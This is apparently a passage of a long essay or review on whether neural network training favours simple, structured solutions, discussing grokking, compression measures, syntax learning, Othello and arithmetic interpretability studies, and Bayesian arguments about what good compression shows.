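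The theory also predicts that a network can lose a rule it has already learned. Varma and colleagues took a network that answered every test pair correctly and continued training it on a small subset of the same data. When the subset was below a certain size, the network's accuracy on other pairs fell almost to zero. As they had predicted, this threshold was the same for every strength of weight decay. They also trained 200 networks on data sets near this threshold, where the two circuits should be about equally efficient. At least six ended up with middling accuracy, including one that settled at 83%.

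Varma and colleagues made these unusual predictions before running the experiments. The finding that a network can lose a rule it has learned is especially informative. Evidence from the order of learning had faced the objection that a network might not keep what it learns first. Here the final solution depended on which circuit was more efficient, regardless of which the network had learned first. In a simplified simulation where the two circuits were equally quick to learn, the delay disappeared, but the network still ended up with the general circuit. So grokking's long delay makes the competition visible but isn't essential to the outcome.

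The weak point of this explanation is that it relies on weight decay. Nanda's networks did not grok without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, but Power's best-known run grokked without any. Varma and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that gradient descent itself mildly favours small weights, which would also explain why grokking is slower without weight decay.

### Starting weights, data and design

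Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, found that training loss falls and then stays low as weight size increases, while test loss is lowest at an intermediate size. Networks that start with large weights can therefore fit the training data quickly but generalise only once regularisation has shrunk the weights. By controlling weight size, they produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and removed it from arithmetic tasks. Much of the delay thus comes from the training set-up. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking even in linear regression, and could induce it by adding irrelevant inputs to the data.

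*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports earlier findings that changing the training settings could produce a qualitatively different mechanism. Plain networks with one hidden layer used about $n/2$ frequencies for addition modulo $n$, which would be 56 for Nanda's task, while one-layer transformers used far fewer. A network can therefore learn a general rule rather than memorise, yet not find the most economical version of that rule.

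Later work has found the same circular structure in other tasks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that an image-generating model trained on pictures of numbers also grokked addition, using the same trigonometric identities. Multiplication seemed to be an exception, because networks that had learned it used nearly every frequency and the computation looked messy. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to the method of analysis. Modulo a prime, every number except 0 is a power of one particular number, so a network can multiply by adding exponents. Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 (the second power) by 6 (the third), the network adds 2 and 3, and the fifth power is 5, which equals 12 modulo 7. After the researchers reordered the numbers by exponent, they found a few clean frequencies,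 as in addition. How complex the computation looked depended on how it was described, which illustrates Sterkenburg's point about description languages.

Developers can also build a preference for the general rule into a network's architecture. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) starts from the idea that a network will skip the memorising phase if its architecture lacks the freedom required to memorise.

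### Grokking as compression

Weight size is a rough measure of complexity, since weights can change a lot while the function stays the same. Liu, Zhong and Tegmark (2023), in *Grokking as Compression*, proposed counting how many different linear functions a network uses. For each pair of inputs, they moved along the straight line between them and measured how straight the path of the outputs was. Pairs with a straight output path share a linear function, and a formula combines the pairwise scores into one number. If the inputs fall into three equal groups, each with its own linear function, the number is 3.

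They trained small networks on addition modulo 31, on combining rearrangements of four objects and on XOR, which compares two strings of five bits and gives 1 wherever they differ. In all three tasks, the count fell steadily after the network had memorised its training cases and before it generalised. During that period the count was almost linearly related to the test loss, but the sum of squared weights was not. The networks were nearly linear before training, so their complexity rose and then fell.

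In the XOR task, the count rose again after the network had generalised, from about 15 to about 20, and then fell. The researchers point out that a network can treat the four possible pairs of bits separately, giving 4 cases for each of 5 positions (20 in total), or treat (0,1) and (1,0) as one case, giving 3 for each position (15 in total). They think the network switched to the longer solution and back because the longer one worked slightly better at that stage, but they did not inspect the network to check. The count is also informative only for the first hidden layer, and a measure that falls before generalisation does not necessarily cause it.

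### Word order or phrase structure

With enough data, a general rule easily outperforms memorisation, which fails on every new case. In language, two general rules can disagree. To turn "the cat does chase the birds that do sing" into a question, an English speaker moves "does" to the front. A linear rule, which moves the first auxiliary verb, gives this result. So does a hierarchical rule, which moves the main verb's auxiliary and requires knowing how the words group into phrases. The rules differ on "the cat that doesn't sing does sleep". The linear rule produces the ungrammatical "doesn't the cat that sing does sleep?", and the hierarchical rule produces "does the cat that doesn't sing sleep?"

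In 2020, McCoy and colleagues trained networks only on questions that fit both rules, and found that ordinary networks did not learn the hierarchical one. In 2023, Murty and colleagues found that transformers did learn it if training continued long after they had fitted the data. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, traced the disagreement to the training objective. They trained transformers on five tasks of this kind with five objectives. The networks did well on familiar sentence types under all five objectives, but only those trained as language models, which had to predict every word of both the statement and the question, generalised hierarchically on all the tasks. Even so, their accuracy on the new type of English question averaged about 76% over five random starts, with some runs at 100% and others well below.

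The researchers also switched off selected attention heads in a partly trained network that got 30% of the new questions right. With one set of heads switched off, the network got all the new questions right. With another set switched off, it got none of them right but still answered the familiar types perfectly. The network therefore contained both rules, and the researchers could still find both until the end of training. When they added 10,000 examples that contradict the linear rule, they could not find heads that followed it. Training on ambiguous data therefore shifted the balance between the two rules without eliminating either.

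At first sight the linear rule is the simpler one. Ahuja and colleagues argue that this changes when a model has to account for every word and not only the moved one. They tested this on a task about whether a verb agrees with its subject, by writing grammars of two kinds. Hierarchical grammars build phrases inside phrases, while regular grammars produce words from left to right and can follow only the linear rule. They scored each grammar $G$ on the data $D$ by its Bayesian posterior, and the best grammar is the one that minimises

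$$-\log_2 P(G) - \log_2 P(D \mid G)$$

This is a two-part code, in which larger grammars have a lower prior probability $P(G)$ and so take more bits to encode. A hierarchical grammar can define a noun phrase once and refer to it wherever one can occur, whereas a left-to-right grammar has to repeat the options at each place. If the definition takes 100 bits and each reference to it takes 5, allowing a noun phrase in four places takes 120 bits in the hierarchical grammar and 400 in the left-to-right one.

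Transformers generalised hierarchically where the hierarchical grammar scored better, and failed to do so in one case where the regular grammar scored better. Because the analysis accounts for both the successes and the failure, it is better evidence than a finding that networks tend to generalise hierarchically. But it relies on a correlation over a few small data sets. The researchers also chose the grammars and how to measure their length, and the sentences came from an artificial grammar, so a short grammar for them was bound to exist.

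### Simple models inferred from a prompt

In in-context learning, a language model picks up a new task from examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. *In-Context Learning and Occam's Razor* (Elmoznino, Marty and colleagues, 2024) shows that the loss for in-context learning accounts for the length of the learned model, which the usual loss for ordinary training leaves out. The language model predicts each example from those before it, and the sum of its losses equals the prequential code length that Blier and Ollivier used to compress labels. It therefore lowers its total loss by inferring models that take few examples to identify, which is also what made a feature simple in the experiments of Marty and colleagues.

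Elmoznino and colleagues trained transformers on many small data sets, such as noisy points along a line. In a control version, the network had to give the answers for examples already in its prompt. The standard version did better than the control on new examples when prompts were short, and equally well when they were long. Given 15 noisy points, the control fitted wiggly curves, while the standard version stayed close to the true curve. The standard version also needed fewer examples than a separate network trained with SGD. But on a harder task based on the code-breaking game Mastermind, SGD did better with many examples, because the transformer fitted the prompt too loosely.

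This pressure arises from the loss, without weight decay. However, it applies to the model inferred from the prompt, not to the network's weights. A complete code would also have to include the length of the weights. What counts as simple also depends on the training tasks. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, did worse at Mastermind than a small transformer trained for the game, and worse than a baseline that predicted each answer from how often it had come up in the prompt.

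### True answers and consistent errors

If training favours compressible solutions, it might also favour true statements over false ones, because the truth is consistent and mistakes vary. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this by training transformers on 5,000 mathematical problems, each appearing once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The errors were random in one version, while in another a single false rule produced the wrong solution to every problem of a given type.

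Researchers usually score such a test by checking whether the model gives the correct solution a higher probability than one wrong solution. Krestnikov shows that this is misleading. If an error can take ten forms and the model only reproduces the frequencies in its training data, the correct solution gets 50% and each wrong one 5%, so the correct one always scores higher. Krestnikov therefore compared the correct solution with all possible errors together, so that reproducing the frequencies gives 50%.

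When the competing solutions contained random errors, a model with 86 million weights gave the correct solution a 59.0% share, while the usual comparison favoured it in 87.4% of cases. Smaller models favoured neither solution when measured by share, although this measure understates what they have learned. When the competing solutions followed a consistent false rule, the correct solution's share was between 43.5% and 48.8% at every model size. Most of the shortfall below 50% arose because the false solutions were slightly shorter. The models also did not favour true Wikipedia paragraphs over versions with names consistently replaced, so that every "France" became "Japan".

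The results for random and consistent errors are what a two-part code would predict, but a more direct test failed. Krestnikov used false rules that added one of $L$ stored numbers to a product, and raised $L$ from 1 to 64. A longer rule should have been easier to reject, but the correct share was 55.6% for the shortest rule and between 51.3% and 52.6% for the longer ones. The result depended on whether the model could predict the error. When the last digit of a visible number determined which wrong answer appeared, the share fell to about 44% in models with 418 million to 3 billion weights, compared with about 55% for random errors. Part of that fall may reflect lower confidence in the correct solution, which was still more probable than the particular wrong answer used in training. Krestnikov has withdrawn an earlier claim that these experiments identify compression as the mechanism, and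 now treats compression only as their motivation.

### When the simpler solution was the structured one

In the experiments where the network learned the structured solution, a short rule had generated the data and the network could compute that rule with small weights. There was also enough data that memorising it would have taken larger weights than computing the rule, and there was usually some pressure towards small weights. When Varma and colleagues reduced the amount of data, the network went back to memorising.

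Modular addition also has no simple approximation. Given only $a$, every value of $a + b$ modulo 113 is equally likely. Varma and colleagues note that their explanation relies on there being no intermediate solutions between the memorised table and the general rule, whereas a language model has to learn spelling, grammar and arithmetic through many circuits that differ in speed and efficiency. The grammar tasks did have a simple alternative, and there the network learned the structured rule only when it had to predict whole sentences, and then not in every run. In Krestnikov's data the alternative was a false rule as regular as the true one, and training did not generally favour either.

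## What has been found inside trained networks

Nanda and colleagues could find the rule inside their modular-addition network partly because one short formula had generated all the data. Othello is a harder case. A player puts a tile on an 8×8 board and turns over every unbroken line of the opponent's tiles between the new tile and another of the player's own. A move is legal only if it turns over at least one tile. A game transcript lists only the squares the players chose, so predicting which moves are legal next requires working out the board or finding some statistical substitute for it.

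### A board inside an Othello network

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer to predict the next move in Othello from game transcripts alone. It was not given the rules or a picture of the board, but the moves it predicted were nearly always legal. The researchers then trained a probe, a separate small network that takes the transformer's activations (the numbers its units produce) and predicts what is on each square. The probe recovered the board with high accuracy, but a linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, did poorly.

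Since a transformer might not use the information that a probe extracts, Li and colleagues altered the activations in the middle of the computation until they matched a different board, and the predicted moves changed to suit that board. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes this as confirmation that the representation has a causal role. Li and colleagues make the slightly weaker claim that the representation can control the network's behaviour in certain situations.

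Earlier researchers had trained a linear probe to read the colour of each tile from the activations of a transformer that predicts Othello moves. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the transformer records whether a tile belongs to the player whose turn it is. Because the transformer predicts moves for both players in turn, the same activations mean a black tile on odd moves and a white one on even moves. A weighted sum of the activations cannot give the colour, because its sign would have to flip at every move. A linear probe trained to classify tiles as "mine", "yours" or "empty" succeeded, and simply adding a vector to the activations changed the predicted moves. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found that a linear probe worked even on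 an Othello transformer with a single layer.

The Othello transformer therefore has internal structure in the full sense, because parts of it correspond to the squares of the board and it uses them to choose a move. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats it as a compelling example of a network that keeps an up-to-date record of a changing situation.

These experiments don't show how the transformer works out the board from the moves. In 2024, Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and two co-authors examined this and reported that the network had learned "a bag of heuristics". *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes one of these rules. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the network marks B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs", meaning the tiles of the player who has just moved. This is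 a reasonable guess, since the move may well have turned that line over, but it is wrong if D4 is empty, and the rule doesn't cover any other part of the board. A person would use one procedure for every square, following each of the eight directions from the new tile until they reach another tile of the same colour, and turning over the tiles in between.

These two findings are compatible. The network accurately represents the board and updates that representation with many narrow rules. So one part of a network can learn structure while another learns heuristics, and a probe for the board would not reveal the heuristics.

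### Arithmetic by many narrow rules

An Othello board has a fixed size, so enough narrow rules can cover it, but addition has no such limit and can be done by a short general method. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four general language models do arithmetic: the 8- and 70-billion-weight versions of Llama 3, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. None had extra training in arithmetic. The main analysis covers the smaller Llama, which treats each whole number up to 1,000 as one token, so a prompt such as "226 − 68 =" has four tokens.

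To find which components matter, the researchers ran the model on one prompt and replaced a single component's output with its output on an unrelated prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If this makes the original answer, 158, less likely and 38 more likely, the component is involved in the calculation. A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the middle and later layers produced the answer. With everything else held at its average activity, these components accounted for 96% of the model's performance on prompts it had answered correctly. About 200 units, or 1.5%, were enough in each of the last 16 layers.

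Nikankin and colleagues then mapped the activity of each important unit over all pairs of numbers. Many of the maps showed simple patterns. One unit was active for subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded when one of the numbers was even or lay in a certain range. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important units for each operation to such patterns.

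No single pattern determines the answer, but several together can. Suppose one unit raises the scores of all answers from 150 to 180, a second raises the scores of all answers ending in 8, and a third raises the scores of all answers from 140 to 165. Only 158 gets a boost from all three.

The researchers confirmed that the model depends on these units by switching them off. Disabling all the units of one type reduced accuracy on the prompts that fit the type by 29% on average, from a starting level of 95%, and accuracy on other prompts fell less. The drop was limited because each prompt activates several types. But when the researchers disabled the units that matched one particular prompt, 25 per layer were enough to bring Pythia's accuracy close to zero. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen important units reduced accuracy far less.

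About half a million additions have a total of at most 1,000, so 3,200 units cannot cover them all by storing one case each. The model has compressed addition a great deal without learning the general rule, a possibility that the inference from compression to structure does not account for.

Nikankin and colleagues searched published copies of Pythia, saved during training, for an earlier method that the heuristics might have replaced, and found none. The earliest copy they examined, from training step 23,000, was the first that was good at arithmetic, and it already relied on heuristics. On average, the heuristics that lasted until step 143,000 accounted for 79% of the heuristics' total contribution in each copy. Unlike the networks in the grokking experiments, which replaced a memorised table with a rule, this model kept adding to its existing heuristics.

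The researchers defined the types of pattern by looking at the maps, and they acknowledge that people tend to impose their own categories on a network. This concern is serious because networks trained on modular multiplication also looked messy until someone reordered the numbers. Zhou and colleagues (2024) reported that language models fine-tuned on arithmetic use periodic features to add, much like the frequencies in modular addition, and some of the narrow patterns could be partial views of such a method. Nikankin and colleagues consider these features only one part of a larger mixture. They also note that people add digit by digit, which a model that reads 226 as one token cannot easily do, so models with single-digit tokens might work differently.

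### Evidence from newer models

Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied Claude, Anthropic's language model, and found that it adds 36 and 59 partly with a rule that Kumar and colleagues quote as "around 40 + around 50 is around 92". This rule cannot produce 95 by itself, so another part of the computation must supply the exact digit. This is another combination of partial rules, in a more recent model than Llama 3.

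Other evidence comes only from models' answers. Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, how many things someone has if they own 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers. It answered 9 in all three trials. When the question was about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 in all three. GPT-4 gets both right. It may have acquired one procedure for adding things of any kind, or separate procedures that now cover more cases, and its correct answers are consistent with either.

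In April 2025, GPT-4o correctly replaced the numbers at chosen positions in a list in three out of three trials, but failed all three trials when it had to replace the words at chosen positions in a sentence. Kumar and colleagues interpret this as a hint that the model uses two separate mechanisms for one task. The evidence is weak because there were so few trials, and because a model also tends to keep sentences grammatical. That tendency could override a single mechanism for finding positions and cause the failures on sentences.

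The detailed analyses cover language models from 2024 or earlier and Othello networks built for research, so they do not show how the strongest models of 2026 do arithmetic. Those models may use more complete collections of heuristics, or they may use general procedures instead.

### A network that predicts orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested for structure by looking at what a network carries over to a new task, without examining its internals. Their guiding example was the step from Kepler, whose ellipses predict where the planets will be, to Newton, whose law of gravity explains the ellipses and applies to much else.

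They simulated 10 million sequences, each giving the positions of a star and up to ten planets at regular intervals, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next position. It did this almost perfectly for solar systems it had not seen, with an $R^2$ (the share of the variation that the predictions account for) above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it, which means that they continued the training briefly on a new task. The transformer now had to output the gravitational force between a planet and its star, which Newton's law gives as

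$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance. For our own solar system, the researchers gave it 1% of the true forces as examples. Its predictions for the rest were poor.

The researchers repeated the exercise with about 10,000 simulated systems and used a program that searches for a short formula to fit a set of numbers. The program returned five different formulas for five samples of the transformer's predictions, none of them close to Newton's. One was proportional to $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which does not involve the distance. As a control, the researchers gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple learner that copies the answers of the most similar examples. The program recovered the right law from that learner's predictions all five times.

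Vafa and colleagues say that the transformer behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. But it probably doesn't contain five laws of gravity. All five samples came from one fine-tuned network, and if that network's predictions follow no short formula, the program will return whichever formula happens to fit the points it receives.

One could also object that the test is unfair because a light planet's orbit hardly depends on its own mass, so the transformer could not have learned that mass from the orbit, whereas the control learner received it. The researchers reduced the force of this objection in three ways. They included two labelled points from every test orbit in the training data, from which a network that knew the law could have worked out the missing constant. In the solar-system test they rescaled the forces for each planet, which removes the mass altogether. They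 also trained a second transformer on pairs of bodies of similar mass, where the motion of both bodies carries information about the masses, but the formula for its predictions was $m_1/e^r$, which is also wrong.

The transformer could do its original training task without representing forces, just as the predictor of high tides works without representing the Moon. In the simulation, planets do not pull on one another, so each one repeats the same ellipse, and a few past positions are enough to predict the rest.

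### Boards with the same legal moves

For Othello, Vafa and colleagues used a test that doesn't require a formula. They assigned a random label, 0 or 1, to each board, fine-tuned a trained transformer on 100 labelled move sequences and recorded its answers for other sequences. They repeated this with 100 sets of labels. Different orders of moves can lead to the same board. If the transformer treats a sequence as the board it produces, it should always give the same answer for sequences that lead to the same board, and often give different answers for sequences that lead to different boards.

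The trained transformer's most likely move was legal 99.9% of the time. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.70 for giving equal boards the same answer and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer that started from random weights and learned only the labelling tasks scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning to play had not improved either score. The trained transformer was worse at telling two boards apart when they allowed the same legal moves (0.46) than when they did not (0.63). One would expect this if it had learned mainly the distinctions that matter for predicting a legal move.

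This result can be consistent with the evidence for a board inside the network, because a random label for a whole board is an arbitrary function of 64 squares. A network that records each square separately still has to learn which combinations go with which label, and it can also use whatever it has recorded about the order of the moves. The results were different for simple functions of the board, such as which colour had more tiles. On that task, the trained transformer reached 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. The network thus carries over a good deal of information about individual squares, but it does not treat identical boards as the same.

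A failure to transfer is therefore weaker evidence than direct examination of the network's internals, because the structure may be present in a form that brief further training does not use. Success would also have been informative, because a network that needs only a few examples to apply the right law to a new problem must already contain something like that law.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three large language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, they gave the models 450 orbital positions and the true force at ten of them, and asked for the remaining values. The prompt did not mention that the values were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, and the formulas fitted to them were wrong. The models' training data included plenty of physics, so the test measured whether they could recognise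 when a known law applies, not whether they could discover one. Five systems are too few to show how often the models would succeed.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

The clearest demonstration that a network's behaviour does not determine its internal organisation comes from a toy setting. Kumar and colleagues studied small networks that take a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre of the image, and output the pixel's colour. Running such a network on every pixel draws a single picture.

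One of their networks came from Picbreeder, a former website where visitors bred pictures by picking their favourites from 15 at a time. A program then made random changes to the networks that generated those favourites, sometimes adding units, to produce the next 15. One line of descent led to a picture of a skull. The researchers rewrote the skull's network in a standard layered form that performs exactly the same computation. They then trained the same architecture from random weights, using gradient descent for 100,000 steps, to reproduce the picture, and the result looks identical to the original.

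Since the inputs are the points of a picture, each unit's activity can also be drawn as a picture. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and lasts through the layers. The network uses only 24 distinct patterns, and different units handle the outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the two halves match only in the final layer, and the earlier patterns are a patchwork, many of them bearing little resemblance to a skull. Gradually changing one weight of the evolved network often makes a sensible change, such as opening the mouth or closing one eye, whereas in the trained network it distorts the skull.

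Kumar and colleagues call the second kind of organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because information about one thing, such as the shape that both halves share, exists in several disconnected copies. It is entangled because things that ought to be independent affect one another. They hypothesise that conventional training tends to produce such representations, perhaps including those in large language models.

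Looking at single units could miss order in the trained network, but combining the units differently made the patterns only slightly more orderly. Changing the weights in random directions still spoiled the picture. Training also produced disorder when the network used ordinary ReLU units and when the target was a butterfly or an apple.

The two networks compute the same function, so they have the same loss and the same complexity by any measure that depends only on outputs. The architecture could represent the more compact solution, and gradient descent found another. However, every pixel of the skull was in the training data and the loss counted only errors in colour, so using the symmetry brought no advantage. There was also no obvious counterpart to the extra data and weight decay that favoured the general rule in grokking. Kumar and colleagues suggest training one network on two skulls,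 or on trillions, to see whether it ever unifies the halves, but they leave open what would happen.

It is also unclear how much gradient descent is to blame. The paper cites a 2011 experiment in which Woolley and Stanley used the evolutionary program behind Picbreeder to try to reproduce fixed target pictures without human selection. The resulting networks were larger than the originals, which suggests that aiming directly at a target matters more than the choice of algorithm. Picbreeder's visitors had come upon symmetry long before anything looked like a skull, and later pictures inherited it. The visitors also chose pictures that appealed to them, which may be why the evolved network's weights control features that people notice.

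Even a perfect preference for short descriptions would not guarantee the organisation that Kumar and colleagues want. For a network that draws one particular skull, using the skull's symmetry would shorten the description, but adding a separate control for the jaw would not, because the jaw never moves in that picture.

### Freeborn's milder version

Freeborn defends a related claim, the fractured understanding hypothesis, which holds that the understanding trained networks achieve usually falls short of the scientific ideal in three ways. The network's variables do not match the natural variables of the domain, it does not explicitly reduce what it models to more basic principles, and its competence is spread over many locally reliable fragments instead of a few reusable ones.

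He draws his cases from geometry, algebra and games, where it is clear what there is to understand. In one, a formula with three terms exactly describes a landscape with a central peak, gentle ripples and a crater. He trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 24 units on 262,144 points from a grid over this landscape. The network approximates the landscape well with flat pieces joined at their edges. The ripples are a product of two cosines, but nothing in the network computes a cosine. This hardly affects accuracy between the grid points. Far outside the grid, however, the true ripples continue, while a ReLU network's outermost pieces extend in straight lines.

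The landscape is a fair example of compression without the generating formula, since the network is far smaller than the list of points. The modular-addition network fits the hypothesis less well. Its variables are angles, which a person would not use to add two numbers, but it applies one method to every pair and so is not fragmented. The Othello network has natural variables but fragmented rules. All three cases are consistent with Freeborn's hypothesis, because he claims only that understanding is often fractured and rarely completely general. This makes the hypothesis plausible but hard to refute with any one network. Kumar and colleagues make a riskier claim about how the parts of a network are organised, which researchers can check by inspecting a single network.

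### Training as lossy compression

*Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, ICLR 2026) measured compression inside language models by how much information about the input their activations retain, rather than by the size of the text or the weights. Lossy compression discards information that doesn't serve a purpose, as an MP3 file drops sounds that people can't hear.

For a language model, the input $X$ is the text so far, the target $Y$ is the text that follows, and $Z$ stands for the activations. The mutual information $I(X;Z)$ is the number of bits that the activations reveal about the input, and $I(Y;Z)$ is the number they reveal about what comes next. An ideal lossy compressor minimises

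$$I(X;Z) - \beta\, I(Y;Z)$$

where $\beta$ says how much a bit about the future is worth. Conklin and colleagues score a model by the ratio $I(Y;Z)/I(X;Z)$, which approaches 1 when every bit that the activations keep about the past is also a bit about the future.

They could not measure this for whole passages, because most passages occur only once. Instead they used one to four tokens, ending with the current one, as the input and the same number of following tokens as the target. They estimated the information by comparing the activations on 10,000 web texts with 100 random directions. They say these estimates are useful for comparing models on the same texts but are not the true values.

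The method showed two phases of training in OLMo 2, an open model family with published copies saved during training. In the versions with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, the activations first gained information about the following text and then, as the loss levelled off, discarded information about the input. The version with 1 billion weights never came close to the ideal ratio. Across 47 openly available models, those with a higher ratio tended to have better average results on six benchmarks, with a rank correlation of 0.52. The amount of information about the following text was almost uncorrelated with the results (0.08), so the link with performance came mainly from discarding information about the input. For a benchmark on following instructions, the correlation with the ratio was only 0.07.

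These results show that better models generally keep less information that is irrelevant to the next few tokens. They do not show that improving the ratio would improve a model, because the 47 models differ in many other ways. Earlier studies of small networks also found that the second phase can depend on the type of unit, and that networks can generalise without it.

The measure cannot distinguish deep from shallow structure, because it records how much the activations reveal about neighbouring tokens. Activations that encode a grammar, a store of common phrases or a collection of heuristics can all score the same. Conklin and colleagues found that most of the information concerns the last four tokens or fewer. They describe a language model as similar to a smoothed n-gram table as wide as the model's context, which is very different from a model of the world.

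Discarding information can also favour a shortcut. In Shah and colleagues' pictures of a digit above a car or a truck, the digit or the vehicle alone determines the label. If a network's activations keep only whether the digit is a zero or a one, they hold one bit about the picture and one bit about the label, so the ratio is 1. A network that recognised the vehicle and ignored the digit would have the same ratio.

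## What follows if training favours simple but shallow solutions

Training may favour simple solutions, but the simplest solution that predicts well may usually be a shallow one, such as a shortcut or a collection of heuristics. If so, the first half of the simplicity premise is true and the second half is false. The experiments with competing features and the heuristics in language models' arithmetic make this realistic for at least some tasks.

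### A bias that is too weak or too strong

Even if training does favour simple solutions, the bias must have the right strength to produce the general rule. If it is too weak, training can end in a memorised table, because nothing fits the training data better. A bias that is too strong makes training stop at a shortcut, because the penalty for the general rule's extra length outweighs the reduction in errors.

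Queloz and Beckmann describe a trade-off between prediction and model length. When it is applied to past data, the learner minimises $L(D_{\text{past}} \mid M) + \lambda L(M)$, so one bit of model length counts as much as $\lambda$ bits of error. For example, a learner might have 10,000 yes/no training labels and three candidate solutions.

| Solution | Model length | Bits left for the labels | Total at λ = 0.05 | Total at λ = 1 | Total at λ = 5 |
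|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised table | 10,000 | 0 | 500 | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Shortcut | 100 | 5,000 | 5,005 | 5,100 | 5,500 |
| General rule | 1,100 | 1,000 | 1,055 | 2,100 | 6,500 |

The general rule has the lowest total only when $\lambda$ is between about 0.11 and 4. If the shortcut were nearly as accurate as the rule and left 1,100 bits instead of 5,000, no value of $\lambda$ would select the rule, because the table would have the lowest total below about 0.11 and the shortcut would have it above that. So a defender of the simplicity premise has to claim that a suitable range exists and that the bias of real networks falls inside it.

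Queloz and Beckmann recommend a higher $\lambda$ to protect against superficial correlations that hold only in past data. This works when the correlations are complicated and take many bits to describe. But a shortcut is a superficial correlation with a short description, so a higher $\lambda$ favours it more strongly.

They also interpret $\lambda$ as a measure of how strongly someone expects a subject to have a simple, unified account. A theoretical physicist may have reason to set it high, and an ethnographer who studies what is particular to one culture may have reason to set it low. A language model learns from physics papers and ethnographies with the same architecture and optimiser, so its simplicity bias, whatever its strength, is unlikely to suit both.

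With very little data, even a strong bias doesn't prevent the network from learning a table. A table of 50 labels takes 50 bits, less than the 100-bit shortcut, so training favours the table at every value of $\lambda$. Marty and colleagues call memorisation the rational solution in such cases, because there are too few examples to justify the length of any structured model.

### What good compression does to the odds

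For example, an observer might initially give a probability of 0.4 to the network having a memorised table, 0.4 to a shallow solution and 0.2 to a structured one. The network then compresses new text well, which a table could not do and the other two would do equally well. The probability of a structured solution rises only to 1/3, and that of a shallow one rises to 2/3.

The observer drops the table and rescales the other two probabilities so that they add up to 1. The structured solution rises to 0.2/0.6, or 0.33, and the shallow one to 0.67. Both gain only because the table is excluded, so the shallow solution is still twice as probable as the structured one.

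Suppose the observer runs a further test, and the result is nine times as likely if the solution is structured as if it is shallow. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that the solution is structured rise from 1:2 to 9:2, a probability of 9/11, or about 0.82.

| Solution | Before | After good compression | After the further test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised table | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| Shallow | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.18 |
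| Structured | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.82 |

Good compression is therefore evidence for a structured solution over a shallow one only if the observer expects the two to compress differently. If good compression were three times as likely from a structured solution, the probability would have risen to 0.6 without any further test. If it were half as likely, the probability would have ended at 0.2, where it started. Both cases can occur. Sutskever's detective story amounts to the claim that only a network that models what happened can gain the last few bits of compression. But in some data, a network that recognises the source of each example can reach a lower loss than one that uses the general rule, and an exceptionally low loss is then evidence for the shallower solution.

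The simplicity premise affects the starting probabilities. If training favours structured solutions, the observer should start with a probability above 0.2 for the structured solution. If it favours shallow ones, the starting probabilities might be 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, and good compression would raise the structured solution's probability only to 0.17. The same test would then raise it to 0.64, and reaching 0.82 would take a result 22.5 times as likely if the solution is structured as if it is not. With a bias towards shallow solutions, the conclusion therefore needs more evidence besides compression, but can still be reached.

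A factor of nine is hard to get. It would take, for example, a test that structured solutions pass 90% of the time and shallow ones 10%. If the tester changes only superficial details and shallow solutions pass 60% of the time, the factor is 1.5, and a pass raises the probability of a structured solution from 0.33 to 0.43. Repeating a similar test adds little, because a shortcut that worked on the first test will probably work on the next.

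In the example, a network learns only one of the solutions, but real networks can mix them. Marty and colleagues note that many features in real tasks are partly predictive and interact, so a network may not have one dominant feature. The figures make most sense when applied to one ability at a time.

### Giving up the inference

One response is that the inference from compression to structure fails. Compression is evidence of structure only if a network with that structure is more likely to compress well than one with a shallow solution. But shallow solutions can compress just as well, as the stenographer's shorthand does for a planetary catalogue of modest size. The two networks that produced the same image of a skull had nearly the same loss but very different internal structure.

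This response is logically correct, but it supports less than sceptics usually want. Freeborn cites critics who describe language models as "stochastic parrots", systems that imitate competence without grasping meaning. Showing that one argument for structure fails does not show that structure is absent, and in the example the structured solution still rose from 0.2 to 0.33. To conclude that the models are stochastic parrots, a sceptic needs separate evidence, from tests or from the networks' internals, that their solutions are shallow.

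If compression carries no information about which kind of solution a network has, then a lower loss should not, by itself, bring fewer errors on cases where a shortcut and a general rule disagree. Researchers could test this by training many networks on the same text and checking whether those with lower loss on new text make fewer of these errors. Any dependable relation would count against giving up the inference from compression to internal structure.

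### Some structure of unknown depth

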